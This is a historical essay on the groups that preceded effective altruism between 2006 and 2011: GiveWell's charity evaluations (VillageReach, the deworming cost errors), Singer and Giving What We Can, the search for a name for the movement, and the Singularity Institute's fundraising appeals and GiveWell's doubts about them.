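# Optimal philanthropy, smart giving and other precursors of effective altruism, 2006–2011

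## The groups and the words they used before 2011

Effective altruism is the attempt to use evidence and reasoning to work out how to do the most good with money or a career. The term also refers to the movement of people who try to act on the answer. The name dates from December 2011, when a small group in Oxford voted on what to call a new charity. Between 2006 and 2011, a charity evaluator in New York, a pledge society in Oxford, the readers of one philosopher, the members of two internet forums and an institute for artificial intelligence were already asking how to do the most good, but they had no common word for what they were doing.

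The Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), is the oldest of these groups. Eliezer Yudkowsky and others founded it in 2000. "Singularity" here meant the creation of minds more intelligent than human ones, and the institute wanted to lower the risks of that. Michael Vassar was its president by the time of GiveWell's *Singularity Summit* (2010). The institute asked for donations to pay for research, but it did not start out as a project about charity. Jeff Kaufman, who ran discussion dinners in Boston, writes in *When Did EA Start?* (2023) that in its first years the institute had no community around it and nobody would have recognised it as effective altruism.

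Yudkowsky also wrote for Overcoming Bias, a group blog about errors of reasoning. LessWrong grew out of it as a forum on the same subject, and was meant to help its members think better, whatever they then chose to do with that skill. Jacy Reese Anthis's *Some Early History of Effective Altruism* (2022) dates LessWrong to 2006, but that is the year Overcoming Bias began. Carl Shulman wrote for both sites, and the *Timeline of Carl Shulman publications* dates his first appearance on LessWrong to March 2009.

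GiveWell began with eight friends who worked in finance and wanted to know where to donate. According to GiveWell's *Our Story*, charities published little that helped, and private foundations refused to share what they had learned. Two of the eight, Holden Karnofsky and Elie Hassenfeld, turned this hobby into an organisation that recommended a few charities and published its reasons. The Australian philosopher Peter Singer had argued since 1972 that people in rich countries ought to give far more to the distant poor. Toby Ord, an Oxford philosopher who applied that argument to his own giving, set up Giving What We Can with William MacAskill (then called Will Crouch). Its members pledged at least a tenth of their income to whichever organisations could best use it to fight poverty in developing countries.

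Felicifia, the smallest of the forums, was a site for utilitarians, who hold that the right act is the one that produces the most well-being. Anthis lists Ord, MacAskill and Shulman among those who posted there, along with Brian Tomasik, who had argued in 2006 that activists should consider making a lot of money and donating it. MacAskill and Ben Todd later built a careers project, 80,000 Hours, partly on that idea. Its name refers to the approximate number of hours in a working life.

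In order of date:

- 23 December 2006: GiveWell's blog opened with a post by Karnofsky.
- December 2006: Seth Baum started Felicifia as a community blog, according to Issa Rice's *Timeline of effective altruism*.
- 2007: Karnofsky and Hassenfeld left their jobs, raised $300,000 from former coworkers and ran GiveWell full-time.
- 2007: Ord launched Giving What We Can informally on Felicifia, as Mollie Gleiberman (2023) records in *Effective Altruism and the strategic ambiguity of ‘doing good’*.
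- 2008: Ryan Carey and Sasha Cooper turned Felicifia into a public forum.
- Early 2009: LessWrong opened.
- 2009: Singer published *The Life You Can Save*, a book on ending world poverty.
- November 2009: Giving What We Can launched formally. It had 64 members within a year, with pledges worth $21 million, by the count in Giving What We Can's *Our History*.
- December 2010: LessWrong held an essay contest on "efficient charity".
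- February 2011: MacAskill and Todd soft-launched their careers project as High Impact Careers, the date that EA Forum's *History of effective altruism* gives.
- October and November 2011: the project went public as 80,000 Hours.

Some of these dates are uncertain. Histories date the start of Giving What We Can to either 2007 or 2009, depending on whether they count the Felicifia launch. The EA Forum's *80,000 Hours* dates that project's founding to July 2011. Rice's timeline lists a soft launch in February 2011 under Giving What We Can, but that group had already been public for more than a year, and the entry belongs under 80,000 Hours.

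GiveWell began informally. Karnofsky's first post, *Nice to meet you* (2006), describes "a bunch of friends doing research in their spare time" and says his mother may be his only reader so far. He gave three reasons for blogging. He wanted to be open about how the group thought, because he couldn't find out how charities such as Oxfam made decisions. He also wanted to keep people interested while the main website moved slowly, and to persuade readers that deciding where to give was a hard and fascinating problem, worth arguing about for its own sake.

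### The arithmetic

Four ideas recur in nearly everything these groups wrote.

Cost per life saved is a charity's spending divided by the number of deaths it prevented. The difficulty is in choosing the figures to divide. One of GiveWell's first four posts, by Hassenfeld, compared the $250,000 price of a Ferrari with saving 250 lives at about $1,000 each. These "lives" were operations to repair obstetric fistula, an injury of childbirth, and he counted each repair as roughly equal to a life saved. Karnofsky replied with a post called "Don't let Elie rip you off!", though he agreed about the fistulas and thought $1,000 was a good deal. Ord did a similar calculation for blindness in the Felicifia thread *An even more ambitious pledge*. He used old annual reports to add up everything the Fred Hollows Foundation had received by the day it cured its millionth patient. The total was £24 million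 in current money, or £24 per cure.

That £24 is an average over the charity's whole past, but a donor needs to know what the next £24 will do. This is the question of room for more funding. Suppose a clinic spends $1 million a year on 1,000 operations, or $1,000 each, and its only surgeon has no free days. At that rate a gift of $100,000 should pay for another 100 operations, but it would pay for none if the clinic couldn't find a second surgeon. The gift would also achieve little if a richer donor was about to pay for the same operations anyway.

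Expected value is a way of comparing safe bets with risky ones. It is calculated by multiplying the size of each possible result by its probability and adding up the products. Suppose a donor can either save 10 lives for certain or pay for a campaign that has a one-in-fifty chance of saving 1,000. The campaign's expected value is 0.02 × 1,000 = 20 lives, so by this rule it is the better choice, even though it has a 98% chance of failing. The comparison depends heavily on the one-in-fifty estimate, which may be little more than a guess for an untried project.

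An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of a permanent loss of humanity's prospects. A disaster that killed half of humanity would be horrible, but it would not count if the survivors rebuilt. With 7 billion people alive, lowering the chance of extinction by one in a million is worth 7,000 lives in expectation. If extinction would also prevent a hundred later generations of the same size, the expected value rises by another 700,000 lives. The philosopher Nick Bostrom had argued in 2003 that humanity could create many billions of happy lives by settling other stars, and on that view a hundred generations is a low estimate. So someone who accepts both expected value and the moral weight of future people can move from funding fistula surgery to reducing extinction risk while using the same method.

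### Eight names for one thing

In March 2012 Kaufman was looking for a term to use in sentences like "I'm organizing an X discussion". His post *A Name for a Movement?* (2012) lists eight candidates: "giving", "smart giving", "effective giving", "high impact philanthropy", "optimal philanthropy", "efficient charity", "smart aid" and "effective altruism". He was leaning towards "smart giving" or "effective giving".

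Kaufman's list dates from three months after the Oxford vote, so it is slightly late evidence for the years before, and he does not say who used which name. Older pages show who used some of the names. "Efficient charity" was LessWrong's term, and the December 2010 contest brought it into common use there. The Singularity Institute used "optimal philanthropy" in a fundraising appeal the same month, defining it as maximising the future expected benefit to humanity per charitable dollar. An earlier appeal, which the institute (now MIRI) keeps on its site, had offered donors "unusually good philanthropic returns".

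Those two names differ in literal meaning. The institute's definition includes probability and the future, while "efficient charity" could mean just cheap bed nets. I doubt many people used the names that precisely.

 

The LessWrong notice *new website on careers for optimal philanthropy* announced 80,000 Hours on 22 November 2011. Its title used only the name "optimal philanthropy", but its text described the project as "related to" both.

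A Reddit forum called "Smart giving" opened on 27 November 2011. There is less evidence for the use of "high impact philanthropy". Anthis remembers it as popular, along with "rational altruism", and the first name of 80,000 Hours was similar. Kaufman names no user of "smart aid". "Giving" by itself was hardly a name, though three of the six groups he counted as the movement had the word in their titles: Giving What We Can, Giving Effectively and Giving Gladly, the blog of his wife, Julia Wise. The other three were GiveWell, 80,000 Hours and Good Intentions are not Enough. He left out LessWrong and the Singularity Institute.

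People switched names freely, sometimes to suit their audience. Four months after leaning towards "smart giving", Kaufman invited LessWrong readers to dinner near Boston using the name they knew, in *Boston MA: Optimal Philanthropy Meetup* (2012). The *Notes from Online Optimal Philanthropy Meetup* from October 2012 include two other names besides the one in the title. One participant on the call described himself as new to "smart giving stuff", and another introduced himself as involved in the Centre for Effective Altruism. By August 2013 the page for the Boston dinners was titled *Effective Altruism Discussions*, but its address still read "optphil".

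Seven of Kaufman's eight names describe a way of giving money away. They suited GiveWell and a society whose members pledged a share of their income, but they suited a careers project much less well. When Anthis asked on Felicifia in January 2010 which careers a utilitarian should consider, the answers fell into three categories: direct service, movement-building and "professional philanthropy", or earning to give, which meant taking a well-paid job to donate much of the income. Only the last has much to do with charity in the ordinary sense. Researchers who chose a field for the good it might do were not practising efficient charity, and they had no other term for what they were doing.

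None of the eight terms on Kaufman's list named a kind of person. A LessWrong commenter once wrote of "optimal philanthropists", but the usual label in Oxford was, jokingly, "super-hardcore do-gooder".

### Two early uses of the later name

The name "effective altruism" had appeared at least twice before the movement adopted it. In January 2003 someone signing as Anand wrote a page called "EffectiveAltruism" on the wiki of SL4, a mailing list about the Singularity. Anand imagined a person with $1,000 to spend and ranked buying a loved one things they don't need as the least altruistic choice. Giving the money to an AIDS foundation was better, and Anand called it wonderful and commendable. But if the donor learned of a use with a greater and longer-lasting effect on humanity, that use would be more altruistic, even if it was less satisfying emotionally. Anand wrote that the best known examples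 were forms of work on the Singularity.

The page compared causes, as later effective altruists would insist on doing, and ranked work on the Singularity first. Anand did not estimate the probability that this work would succeed or the cost of what it would achieve, so the ranking rests only on the size of the potential benefit.

Yudkowsky used the phrase "an effective altruist" on 14 May 2007 in *Scope Insensitivity*, a post on Overcoming Bias. It opens with an experiment in which researchers asked three groups what they would pay to save 2,000, 20,000 or 200,000 birds from drowning in oil ponds. The answers were $80, $78 and $88 respectively. Yudkowsky gave two possible explanations. People may picture one exhausted bird and pay according to how that makes them feel, or they may be paying for a sense of having done their duty, which costs the same however many birds there are. People were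 only a little more sensitive to scale when human lives were at risk. When a risk of death from drinking water rose six-hundredfold, the amount they would pay to remove it rose about fourfold. Yudkowsky concluded that anyone who wants to be an effective altruist has to think with "the part of your brain that processes those unexciting inky zeroes on paper".

In that sentence the phrase is just an adjective and a noun, meaning an altruist who gets results. It recommends a habit of mind without choosing a cause, whereas Anand's page had argued for one cause.

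Neither use spread. When LessWrong reran Yudkowsky's old posts in 2011, the summary in *[SEQ RERUN] Scope Insensitivity* kept the example of the birds but left out the phrase "effective altruist". The notice about 80,000 Hours that November linked to the original post but used the terms "efficient charity" and "optimal philanthropy". Kaufman came across the sentence only in July 2014, more than a year after he had noted that the community had settled on "effective altruism". Some people in Oxford read LessWrong, so a half-remembered phrase may have influenced their choice of name. Yudkowsky was surprised to find the words in his own post, but thought coincidence explained it well enough, because there are only so many things one can call the idea.

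## GiveWell, Peter Singer and Giving What We Can: giving to the world's poor

Singer supplied much of the moral argument for giving to the world's poor, and set it out for general readers in *The Life You Can Save* (2009, revised in 2019). He opens the book by asking readers to imagine that, on their way to work, they see a toddler floundering in a knee-deep pond with nobody else around. Wading in would ruin their shoes and make them late, but nearly everyone agrees that they should do it.

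Singer builds an argument on this from three premises:

1. It is bad when people suffer or die for want of food, shelter or medical care.
2. If you can prevent something bad without giving up anything nearly as important, it is wrong not to.
3. Donations to aid agencies can prevent such suffering and death, and cost the donor nothing of nearly that importance.

It follows that people with money to spare who don't donate are doing something wrong.

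Few people would deny that the suffering is bad. Singer uses the pond example to support the principle about preventing bad things, which makes no exception for distance or for other people who could help but don't. Anyone who would make those exceptions has to explain why other bystanders' inaction doesn't excuse someone who lets a child drown. The principle is also very demanding. After each donation there is another child to save, so the donor must keep giving until the next gift would mean sacrificing something nearly as important as a life.

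The claim that donations work is empirical, and The New York Review of Books noted that most of the book defends it. Cost matters because a donor who can save a life for $200 gives up a few dinners, while one who needs $200,000 may have to give up a house.

Singer doesn't expect people to live by the full argument. He proposes a public standard of roughly 5% of income for people who are financially comfortable, and more for the very rich. In The Nation's *Back Talk* he said he still saw the appeal of giving until no luxuries remained, but thought setting this as the standard would achieve much less. According to Carnegie Council's *The Life You Can Save* (2009), a summary of a talk he gave that March, if the top 90% of Americans gave at least 1% of their income, it would be enough to reach the Millennium Development Goals, the United Nations' targets for reducing poverty.

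Singer's 2009 book is more careful about the cost of saving a life than critics have since suggested. They cite him as claiming that year that $200 saves a life, a figure he had used without much caution in a newspaper article ten years earlier. The charity Nothing But Nets told donors that a $10 mosquito net saves a life, but Singer objects that most children who get a net would have survived without it. The economist Jeffrey Sachs had estimated that 100 nets save one child a year and that a net lasts about five years, so $1,000 worth of nets saves five children, at $200 each. Singer adds that even this figure is unreliable, because nobody knew how many of the nets people used. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *The Ethics of Giving* reported his own range as $200 to $2,000.

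He presents GiveWell as a group trying to get better numbers. When Karnofsky and Hassenfeld asked charities for evidence, they at first thought the charities were being cagey. According to SuperSummary's study guide, they eventually realised that the charities didn't have the data.

### How GiveWell chose charities

GiveWell grew out of a club of colleagues at the hedge fund Bridgewater. The case for a charity evaluator is that donors get little feedback. Unlike someone who buys a bad kettle, a donor who pays for a bad health programme usually doesn't find out that it's bad, because the patients live thousands of miles away. Charities can therefore compete on marketing alone. GiveWell hoped that if even a small share of individual donors followed the evidence, charities would have a reason to produce it.

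Between 2007 and 2011, GiveWell looked for programmes that were backed by good evidence and run by charities with room for more funding. It published its reasoning so that others could find mistakes in it.

Cost per life saved mattered less in GiveWell's choice of charities than outsiders often assumed. Its 2007 business plan listed ambitious measures, such as how many people a charity had moved, per dollar, into jobs that could support a comfortable life. In GiveWell's *Maximizing cost-effectiveness via critical inquiry* (2011), Karnofsky explained that the available estimates had turned out to be extraordinarily rough. GiveWell therefore used cost as a threshold. Once a charity's estimated cost was low enough, the strength of the evidence mattered more than an even lower estimate.

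He illustrated this with a model that scores the good done by a $1,000 donation, with 0 for an average charity and 1 for a charity one standard deviation better. Before investigating a charity, a donor expects a score of 0, with a standard deviation of 1. A back-of-the-envelope estimate then gives a score of X, with a standard deviation also of X because a bigger claim leaves more room for error. Weighting each figure by its precision (one divided by the variance) gives a combined estimate of X/(1 + X²).

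Past a certain point, a higher estimate lowers the value a donor should expect. When X is 1, the donor should expect 0.5, but when X is 10, the donor should expect only about 0.1. With K independent estimates that all equal X, the formula becomes KX/(K + X²), so four estimates of 10 raise the expected value to about 0.38. More evidence can therefore help more than a higher estimate. Karnofsky thought that formal cost calculations were rarely independent, though, because they tended to share data and assumptions. He preferred to check a charity's story from several angles, as an investigative journalist would.

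Carl Shulman objected in the comments that the bell curve was the wrong starting point. Vaccination in poor countries appeared to save lives hundreds of times more cheaply than typical spending in rich ones, yet a donor who really believed in the bell curve would have to reject such a gap whatever the evidence. Ord agreed, and gave smallpox eradication as an example. Karnofsky conceded that nobody should apply a bell curve directly to lives saved, but said the analysis still worked on a logarithmic scale. His reply keeps the general lesson but leaves open the practical question of how large a claim has to be before it becomes suspicious.

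### VillageReach at $545 per life

VillageReach, which GiveWell ranked first from 2009 until late 2011, illustrates the method. The charity ran a pilot project in Mozambique's Cabo Delgado province from 2002 to 2007. Clinics there had often run out of vaccines and had closed during working hours while staff fetched more. VillageReach sent its own teams to deliver supplies every month.

The evidence that vaccines save lives was already strong, so GiveWell needed to know whether VillageReach's deliveries had increased how many children were vaccinated. Clinics had reported far fewer shortages, and vaccination coverage had risen more than in the neighbouring province of Niassa. GiveWell (2009) called the case "quite compelling" and thought VillageReach could productively use up to $2.5 million more over the next year. Hassenfeld gave his own donation to VillageReach that December. Karnofsky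 agreed with the ranking but gave to the Stop Tuberculosis Partnership because of his personal values.

GiveWell (2011) set out the cost calculation as follows:

1. VillageReach had spent about $41 for each additional child fully immunised. GiveWell credited it with the difference in coverage between the two provinces from 2003, assumed no effect after 2008, and included the costs of a second, smaller project without counting any benefit from it.
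2. *Disease Control Priorities in Developing Countries*, a large reference work on health spending, implied that $15 per immunised child corresponds to $200 per death averted. In other words, immunising about 13 children prevents one death.
3. Multiplying $41 by 200/15 gives roughly $545 per life saved.

GiveWell left the Mozambican government's spending out of its calculation because it wanted to know what donors' money had achieved. VillageReach's own figure included government costs and was much lower, at $5.76 per child.

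GiveWell took VillageReach off its top list in November 2011 because the charity no longer needed money in the short term. Donors had given it over $2 million on GiveWell's recommendation. The doubts about the evidence came mostly afterwards. GiveWell (2012) listed what had gone wrong, including that it hadn't asked for the raw data on vaccine shortages until September 2011. Recorded shortages had fallen almost to zero in 2006, but many clinics had no records for nearly half of that year. A clinic that nobody visited may well have run out, although VillageReach replied that vaccines often got through anyway.

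The comparison with Niassa also became weaker. GiveWell's re-analysis of July 2012 used a newer survey, which showed a larger rise in vaccination in Niassa, where VillageReach had not been working. Rates had stayed flat in most other provinces, which counts in the charity's favour, but something else might have helped both northern provinces. GiveWell's staff considered in *Rethinking VillageReach's pilot project* (2012) whether local governments had spent pooled foreign aid on vaccines, but could not find out. GiveWell had no record of having asked about Niassa in 2009. Ian Turner, a donor, had asked VillageReach about it before giving that year, and was told that Mozambique was still recovering from civil war and floods.

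GiveWell still thought that VillageReach might have caused the improvement, and called VillageReach's evaluation the best it had seen a charity make of its own programme. But GiveWell had already begun to doubt the reference work behind the figure of $200 per death, and in its next review GiveWell (2013) wrote that it no longer had confidence in its 2009 cost estimate of $545.

These figures are all out of date. GiveWell's *Our Top Charities*, updated in September 2025, gives average costs per life saved of $3,500 for vitamin A supplements to $5,500 for malaria nets, for grants made from 2022 to 2024. Those are about six to ten times the VillageReach figure, before adjusting for inflation. In GiveWell's *Scrutinizing One of Our Longest-Funded Programs* (2026), Hassenfeld put the cost of vitamin A programmes at between $1,000 and $8,500 per life saved, depending on the location.

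### A tenth of income

Giving What We Can asked members to give less than Singer's full argument required but, except for the very rich, more than his public standard. The pledge lasted for the rest of a member's working life and covered only poverty in developing countries, so gifts to animal charities or research on extinction risks did not count. The society launched with 23 members. A year later it had 64 members and counted $21 million in pledges, or about $328,000 per member. That figure makes sense only as a lifetime total, with most of the money not due to be given for decades.

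A fixed share has practical advantages over Singer's principle. Members know when they have kept their promise, and don't have to decide with every small purchase whether to give the money away instead. But the case for the pledge was strongest if some programmes did far more good than others. According to figures in *Disease Control Priorities*, $1 spent on treating intestinal worms bought as much health as $34 spent on family planning. On those figures, someone who gave a tenth of their income to deworming would do more than three times as much good as someone on the same income who gave all of it to family planning.

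### Karnofsky reviews Singer

Karnofsky reviewed *The Life You Can Save* in the week it went on sale in the United States. GiveWell's *Review of The Life You Can Save, by Peter Singer* (2009) begins with his disclosures that the book featured GiveWell prominently, that part of the proceeds were going to GiveWell, and that he had received an advance copy. He wrote that he had strong incentives to get people to buy the book.

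Karnofsky found the moral argument hard to escape, and said it had left him with no excuse except "I'm really selfish". He was less sure about the facts. The economist William Easterly had used GiveWell's own difficulties in finding good charities to argue that saving a life was not as simple as people made it sound, and Karnofsky thought he had a point. GiveWell's top charity at the time was Population Services International (PSI), which sold subsidised condoms and mosquito nets. Karnofsky estimated that PSI could save a life for $1,000, but he did not know how far to trust its data on whether the right people got the products and used them properly. There was no charity he was even 90% confident would use a donor's $1,000 well.

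He then considered a much worse case, in which 90% of PSI's work achieved nothing and the rest went as well as he thought. Saving a life would then cost $10,000. He thought that was still cheap enough for Singer's challenge to apply. But it also meant that picking a charity and holding it accountable was "at least as important as giving generously".

GiveWell stood to gain from that conclusion as well as from the book, since its work was picking charities. But a reviewer who only wanted to sell copies would have been unlikely to tell readers that the average charity probably wasn't using their money well.

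Two years before 80,000 Hours began, one reader, a graduate student on a $30,000 stipend, asked whether he ought to find a better-paid job so that he could donate more. Karnofsky answered that, all else equal, earning more and giving more was morally better, but that some jobs do more for society than their pay suggests.

### The deworming error

In 2009 Karnofsky had doubted whether charities carried out their programmes well. Two years later GiveWell found that the research on the programmes themselves could be badly wrong. *Disease Control Priorities* put the cost of treating intestinal worms at $3.41 per DALY (disability-adjusted life-year, a year of healthy life lost to illness or early death). GiveWell's *Errors in DCP2 cost-effectiveness estimate for deworming* (2011) reported that staff had obtained the original spreadsheet, after months of letters to six scholars, and found five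 errors in it. Correcting them raised the cost to $326.43 per DALY. A separate misprint had put the cost of treating schistosomiasis, another worm disease, at $3.36 to $6.92 instead of the calculated $336 to $692.

Nearly all the benefit in the spreadsheet came from one symptom, a lasting loss of mental ability caused by roundworm. Three of the errors exaggerated it:

- The source table counted children at risk of the symptom, and only about 5% of them had it. The spreadsheet treated them all as ill.
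- The table's rates worked out to 45,060 children at risk per million. The spreadsheet used the same number for a group of only 208,530 children, which made the symptom look about five times as common.
- Someone had switched two severity scores. Losing five to ten IQ points got a score of 0.463, on a scale where blindness is 0.6 and death is 1. The correct score was 0.024.

As a result, a symptom that affected 0.23% of Latin American children aged 5 to 14 appeared to affect 22% of them. GiveWell pointed out that this would mean 11.2 million DALYs lost in that group alone, when the official worldwide total for roundworm was 915,000. An expert who had checked the spreadsheet would probably have noticed the error.

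GiveWell thought the corrected figure overstated the cost of deworming, partly because it left out lifelong effects. GiveWell's own best estimate was $30 to $80 per DALY, still roughly nine to 23 times the published cost.

Giving What We Can had relied heavily on such estimates. At its launch it estimated that deworming cost about $5 per DALY, and it could find no more cost-effective use of a donation. GiveWell had used the report too. MacAskill replied in the comments that the research was extremely valuable, and that he had been wrong to treat the report as authoritative. But he didn't want people to give up on cost estimates altogether. If a few months of checking could change a figure a hundredfold, he argued, the world should be paying for more of this research. He also worried that GiveWell took a deliberately critical stance, and so might miss reasons why deworming was better than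 it looked. Alexander Berger of GiveWell answered that they had not set out to debunk anything. He said they were seriously considering recommending a deworming charity, and that some of the errors had made deworming look worse.

The sharpest exchange was between Berger and the philosopher Nick Beckstead. Beckstead still thought another of the report's highly rated estimates had a 90% chance of being free of a hundredfold error and a 70% chance of being free of a tenfold one, which he considered good enough to make the estimates an important tool. Berger replied that about 97% of the report's estimates lay within a factor of 100 of the average, and 69% within a factor of ten. Beckstead's probabilities were therefore consistent with every programme being equally good and all the differences between the estimates being errors. This seems to me the strongest point in the discussion, because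 a ranking is useful only if the real differences are larger than the errors.

A year later, Giving What We Can's *Neglected Tropical Diseases* (2012) accepted the corrections and adopted GiveWell's newer estimate of about $5,000 per life saved, or roughly $170 per DALY. It argued that the true cost was probably lower, mainly because its recommended charities eventually handed their programmes over to governments. If a charity starts deworming 20 years before the government would have and hands over after two, it has paid for two years of treatment but added 20, so its money has gone ten times as far. Giving What We Can thought a factor of ten was probably unrealistic but five was not implausible, which would lower the cost to $34 per DALY.

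Nobody had measured this multiplier. Giving What We Can said its charities had a very good record of handing over their programs, but VillageReach's attempt to do so in Cabo Delgado had failed, and the government had let the old system return. The two groups still came to recommend some of the same charities, and by 2012 both recommended the Schistosomiasis Control Initiative, which treats parasitic worm infections.

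### Does the duty to give need a price?

By 2013 critics of Singer were attacking the claim that some number of dollars saves a life, often with figures that came from GiveWell. Karnofsky answered in GiveWell's *The moral case for giving doesn’t rely on questionable quantitative estimates* (2013) that the critics had a point about the numbers, and that Singer would do better to leave the numbers out. His example was GiveDirectly, a charity that sends cash to poor households. Out of a $1,000 donation, about $900 reaches people who live on around 65 cents a day. A family of four at that level consumes about $950 a year, so the gift could nearly double what they consume in a year. Whether or not this saves a life, the money helps them far more than it would help the donor.

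Jonah Sinick, a former GiveWell analyst who had made his own estimates of the cost of deworming, agreed that there was a strong case for giving but thought Karnofsky had conceded too much. Singer's pond example is persuasive because a child's life is worth far more than a pair of shoes. Some of GiveDirectly's recipients use the money to replace a thatched roof with a metal one, which is useful but not comparable to rescuing a drowning child. Sinick estimated that real opportunities to give were at most a tenth as cost-effective as the one in Singer's example. He worried that people who took the example literally were neglecting other ways to do good, including through their own work.

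Another commenter made the point by converting the amounts into working time. GiveWell's top charity then needed about $2,300 to save a life, which would take two months to earn working full-time at the US minimum wage, while $200 would take about a week.

Karnofsky replied that this required more precision than anyone could have. I think he was right that the duty to give generously doesn't depend on whether a life costs $500 or $5,000. But Sinick was asking whether giving to the poor was the best thing a person could do, and a factor of ten can easily change that answer. Karnofsky also said he knew of no one who had given to fight poverty and would have done something else if they had known the real costs. Vipul Naik, another reader, replied that his desire to donate had fallen considerably as GiveWell raised its estimates.

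## The Singularity Institute's appeal to donors and GiveWell's objections

The Singularity Institute's case for donations started from the idea that humans dominate the planet because they are more intelligent than other animals. It argued that if people built machines more intelligent than themselves, those machines could design still better ones. This "intelligence explosion" might happen too fast for anyone to correct a mistake. The result could be extinction unless the machines' goals fitted human interests, in which case it could be enormously good. The institute called an AI with such goals "Friendly", and its mission was to make sure that the first AI more intelligent than humans was Friendly.

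A donor who accepts this doesn't have to think that a donation will probably make the difference, because the stakes are so large that even a tiny reduction in the risk has a high expected value. Anna Salamon, who worked at the institute, estimated that value in a talk at the Singularity Summit, the institute's annual conference. Steven Kaas's *Bayesian Adjustment Does Not Defeat Existential Risk Charity* gives her estimate as eight lives saved per dollar of research on AI risk, counting only people already alive. At that rate, $545, which GiveWell thought would save one life through VillageReach, would save 4,360 lives. Even if Salamon's estimate were a thousand times too high, AI research would still save about four times as many lives per dollar as VillageReach. Anand's wiki page of 2003 had ranked causes in the same order without any figures.

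The institute made this case in terms of charity in *Announcing the Tallinn-Evans $125,000 Singularity Challenge*, an appeal dated 21 December 2010. It asked readers whether they were interested in "optimal philanthropy", which it defined as the greatest expected future benefit to humanity per dollar. A donor who adopted that definition had already accepted much of the institute's argument, because the definition includes benefits to people who haven't been born yet and gives weight to projects that will most likely fail.

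The appeal listed research fellowships, conference talks, a draft book on rationality and a Summit with more than 600 attendees, but it did not estimate how much a dollar would lower the risk. A year later, MIRI's *2011 Machine Intelligence Research Institute Winter Fundraiser* (2011) still listed "a well-researched document" on existential risk reduction as optimal philanthropy among its plans for the coming year, so the institute was using the phrase in appeals before writing out the full argument for it.

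### What the institute raised and spent

Jaan Tallinn, a founder of Skype, and Edwin Evans, who ran a mobile software startup, offered to match every donation made by 20 January 2011, up to $125,000. MIRI later announced that donors had given the full amount, for a total of $250,000. It had run a similar drive with a $100,000 match the previous winter. That drive was still $11,840 short on its last day, according to Razib Khan's *Singularity Institute Research Challenge* (2010).

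Two more drives followed in 2011. MIRI's *Announcing the $125,000 Summer Singularity Challenge* (2011) offered another $125,000 match, from a longer list of backers, until 31 August. MIRI's *2011 Summer Matching Challenge Success!* (2011) reported that donors had met the full match two days early, again bringing the total to $250,000. The winter drive, which ran until 20 January 2012, had a target of $100,000 to pay for a new website, research papers and the next Summit.

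The summer announcement said that donors could double their impact. This was true only if the backers would otherwise have kept their money or spent it on something less useful.

Some LessWrong readers thought carefully about such incentives. During one of the $125,000 drives, a reader with a spare $1,100 planned to give all of it if the drive succeeded, and to have Microsoft match it. If the drive reached only 80% of its target, the reader would give 80% of the money and spend the rest on a party. The plan gave other people a further reason to donate. Small donations also helped the institute meet a legal requirement that US charities of its type receive a certain share of their support from the public. The institute was running short of that share, so more small gifts would let it accept more from its largest donors.

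Other readers were reluctant to donate. One commenter on *GiveWell.org interviews SIAI*, a 2011 LessWrong discussion, had given £10 and then stopped because the institute seemed to keep its work secret and outsiders couldn't tell what a donation achieved.

The best account of the institute's finances is in Karnofsky's notes from a February 2011 interview with its staff. The institute spent about $500,000 a year. Yudkowsky earned about $80,000, Vassar $60,000, the chief operating officer Amy Willey $50,000 and Salamon $36,000, while the programme for visiting fellows cost about $15,000 a month. The institute had raised between $500,000 and $700,000 over the previous year, including $250,000 from Peter Thiel, a co-founder of PayPal. Willey added by email that gross receipts for 2009 had been $631,794. At that rate of spending, a successful matching drive could fund about half a year's work,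 as could Thiel's contribution.

### Karnofsky's first verdict

GiveWell's followers had asked several times what it thought of the institute, and Karnofsky replied on 29 June 2010 in the post about the Singularity Summit. He said he knew the subject only from reading LessWrong and Overcoming Bias and talking to Vassar. He liked how seriously people there thought about doing as much good as possible, and wrote that their values "overlap strongly with ours". He also thought AI carried enormous risks and benefits, and that it was a shame so many people laughed the subject off. But he did not think the institute was a strong opportunity for donors. He planned to attend that year's Summit and said he might change his mind in either direction.

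In GiveWell's comment thread, Paul Crowley asked whether any charity for people alive today could compete with even a small reduction in existential risk. Karnofsky agreed with the implied point "if taken literally", but thought it fell far short of showing that donors should support existential risk charities. He was bothered that most of the arguments he heard would have sounded equally good whatever the facts about the world, the project or the people running it. Ian Turner, the donor who had questioned VillageReach about Niassa, pointed out that a charity trying to prevent extinction might cause it.

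Karnofsky also worried about falling for "Pascal's mugging", Yudkowsky's name for a problem about expected value. In it, a stranger demands five dollars and threatens to use magic powers to harm a vast number of people if you refuse. However unlikely you think the threat is, the stranger can name a number of people large enough that paying seems the better bet.

Nick Beckstead answered that low odds don't by themselves make an argument a Pascal's mugging. A voter in some swing states has about a one-in-ten-million chance of deciding a US presidential election, yet voting is not absurd. Lowering the risk of extinction by one percentage point would save 70 million lives in expectation, counting only the 7 billion people already alive, and Beckstead thought that mattered more than a good election result. A one-in-ten-million chance of achieving this lowers the risk by one in a billion, and he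 found it plausible that a lifetime of effective donations could do that much. That would save seven lives in expectation, far fewer than a lifetime of donations to VillageReach would save, so on these figures the case for donating to reduce existential risk depends on future generations.

Karnofsky accepted the point about low odds. He would pay to avert a one-in-a-billion chance of a billion deaths if he trusted the numbers. He used "mugging" to mean a case where he had no idea of the probability, except that it seemed very low, and his mind was too imprecise to assign a number small enough to justify refusing.

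Beckstead replied that people can often set a lower limit on a probability without knowing it exactly. He couldn't say how likely the copper market was to do very well in 30 years, but he was sure the chance was at least one in a thousand. The same could be true of existential risks. This is a reasonable way to show that a danger deserves attention, but it doesn't give a lower limit for the chance that a particular charity will reduce that danger, which was the number Karnofsky said he couldn't provide. Karnofsky added that anyone who put the institute's chance of success above 0.01% would reach a different conclusion.

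### The interview of February 2011

Karnofsky next interviewed Jasen Murray, who ran the fellows programme, with a few others present. He asked GiveWell's usual question about room for more funding and was told, "At the moment, we don't have immediate plans for more funding". Murray and the others mentioned some possible uses. Vassar wanted to assemble experts to make sense of confusing research on subjects such as nutrition, and the institute was considering better living and working space. A team to build a Friendly AI might one day cost several million dollars a year, but the groundwork did not yet exist.

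Karnofsky said he agreed with many of the institute's most controversial views, including that an unfriendly AI could end humanity, but he doubted that its staff could do anything about it. He saw few achievements that others had tried and failed to match, and the institute's publications were in philosophy. He suggested that a group with rare insight into intelligence should be able to sell something harmless along the way, such as speech recognition or translation software. The staff replied that publishing ideas useful for AI in general might help someone build a dangerous AI first. This was a coherent reason for secrecy, but secrecy also gave donors less evidence for judging the institute's work.

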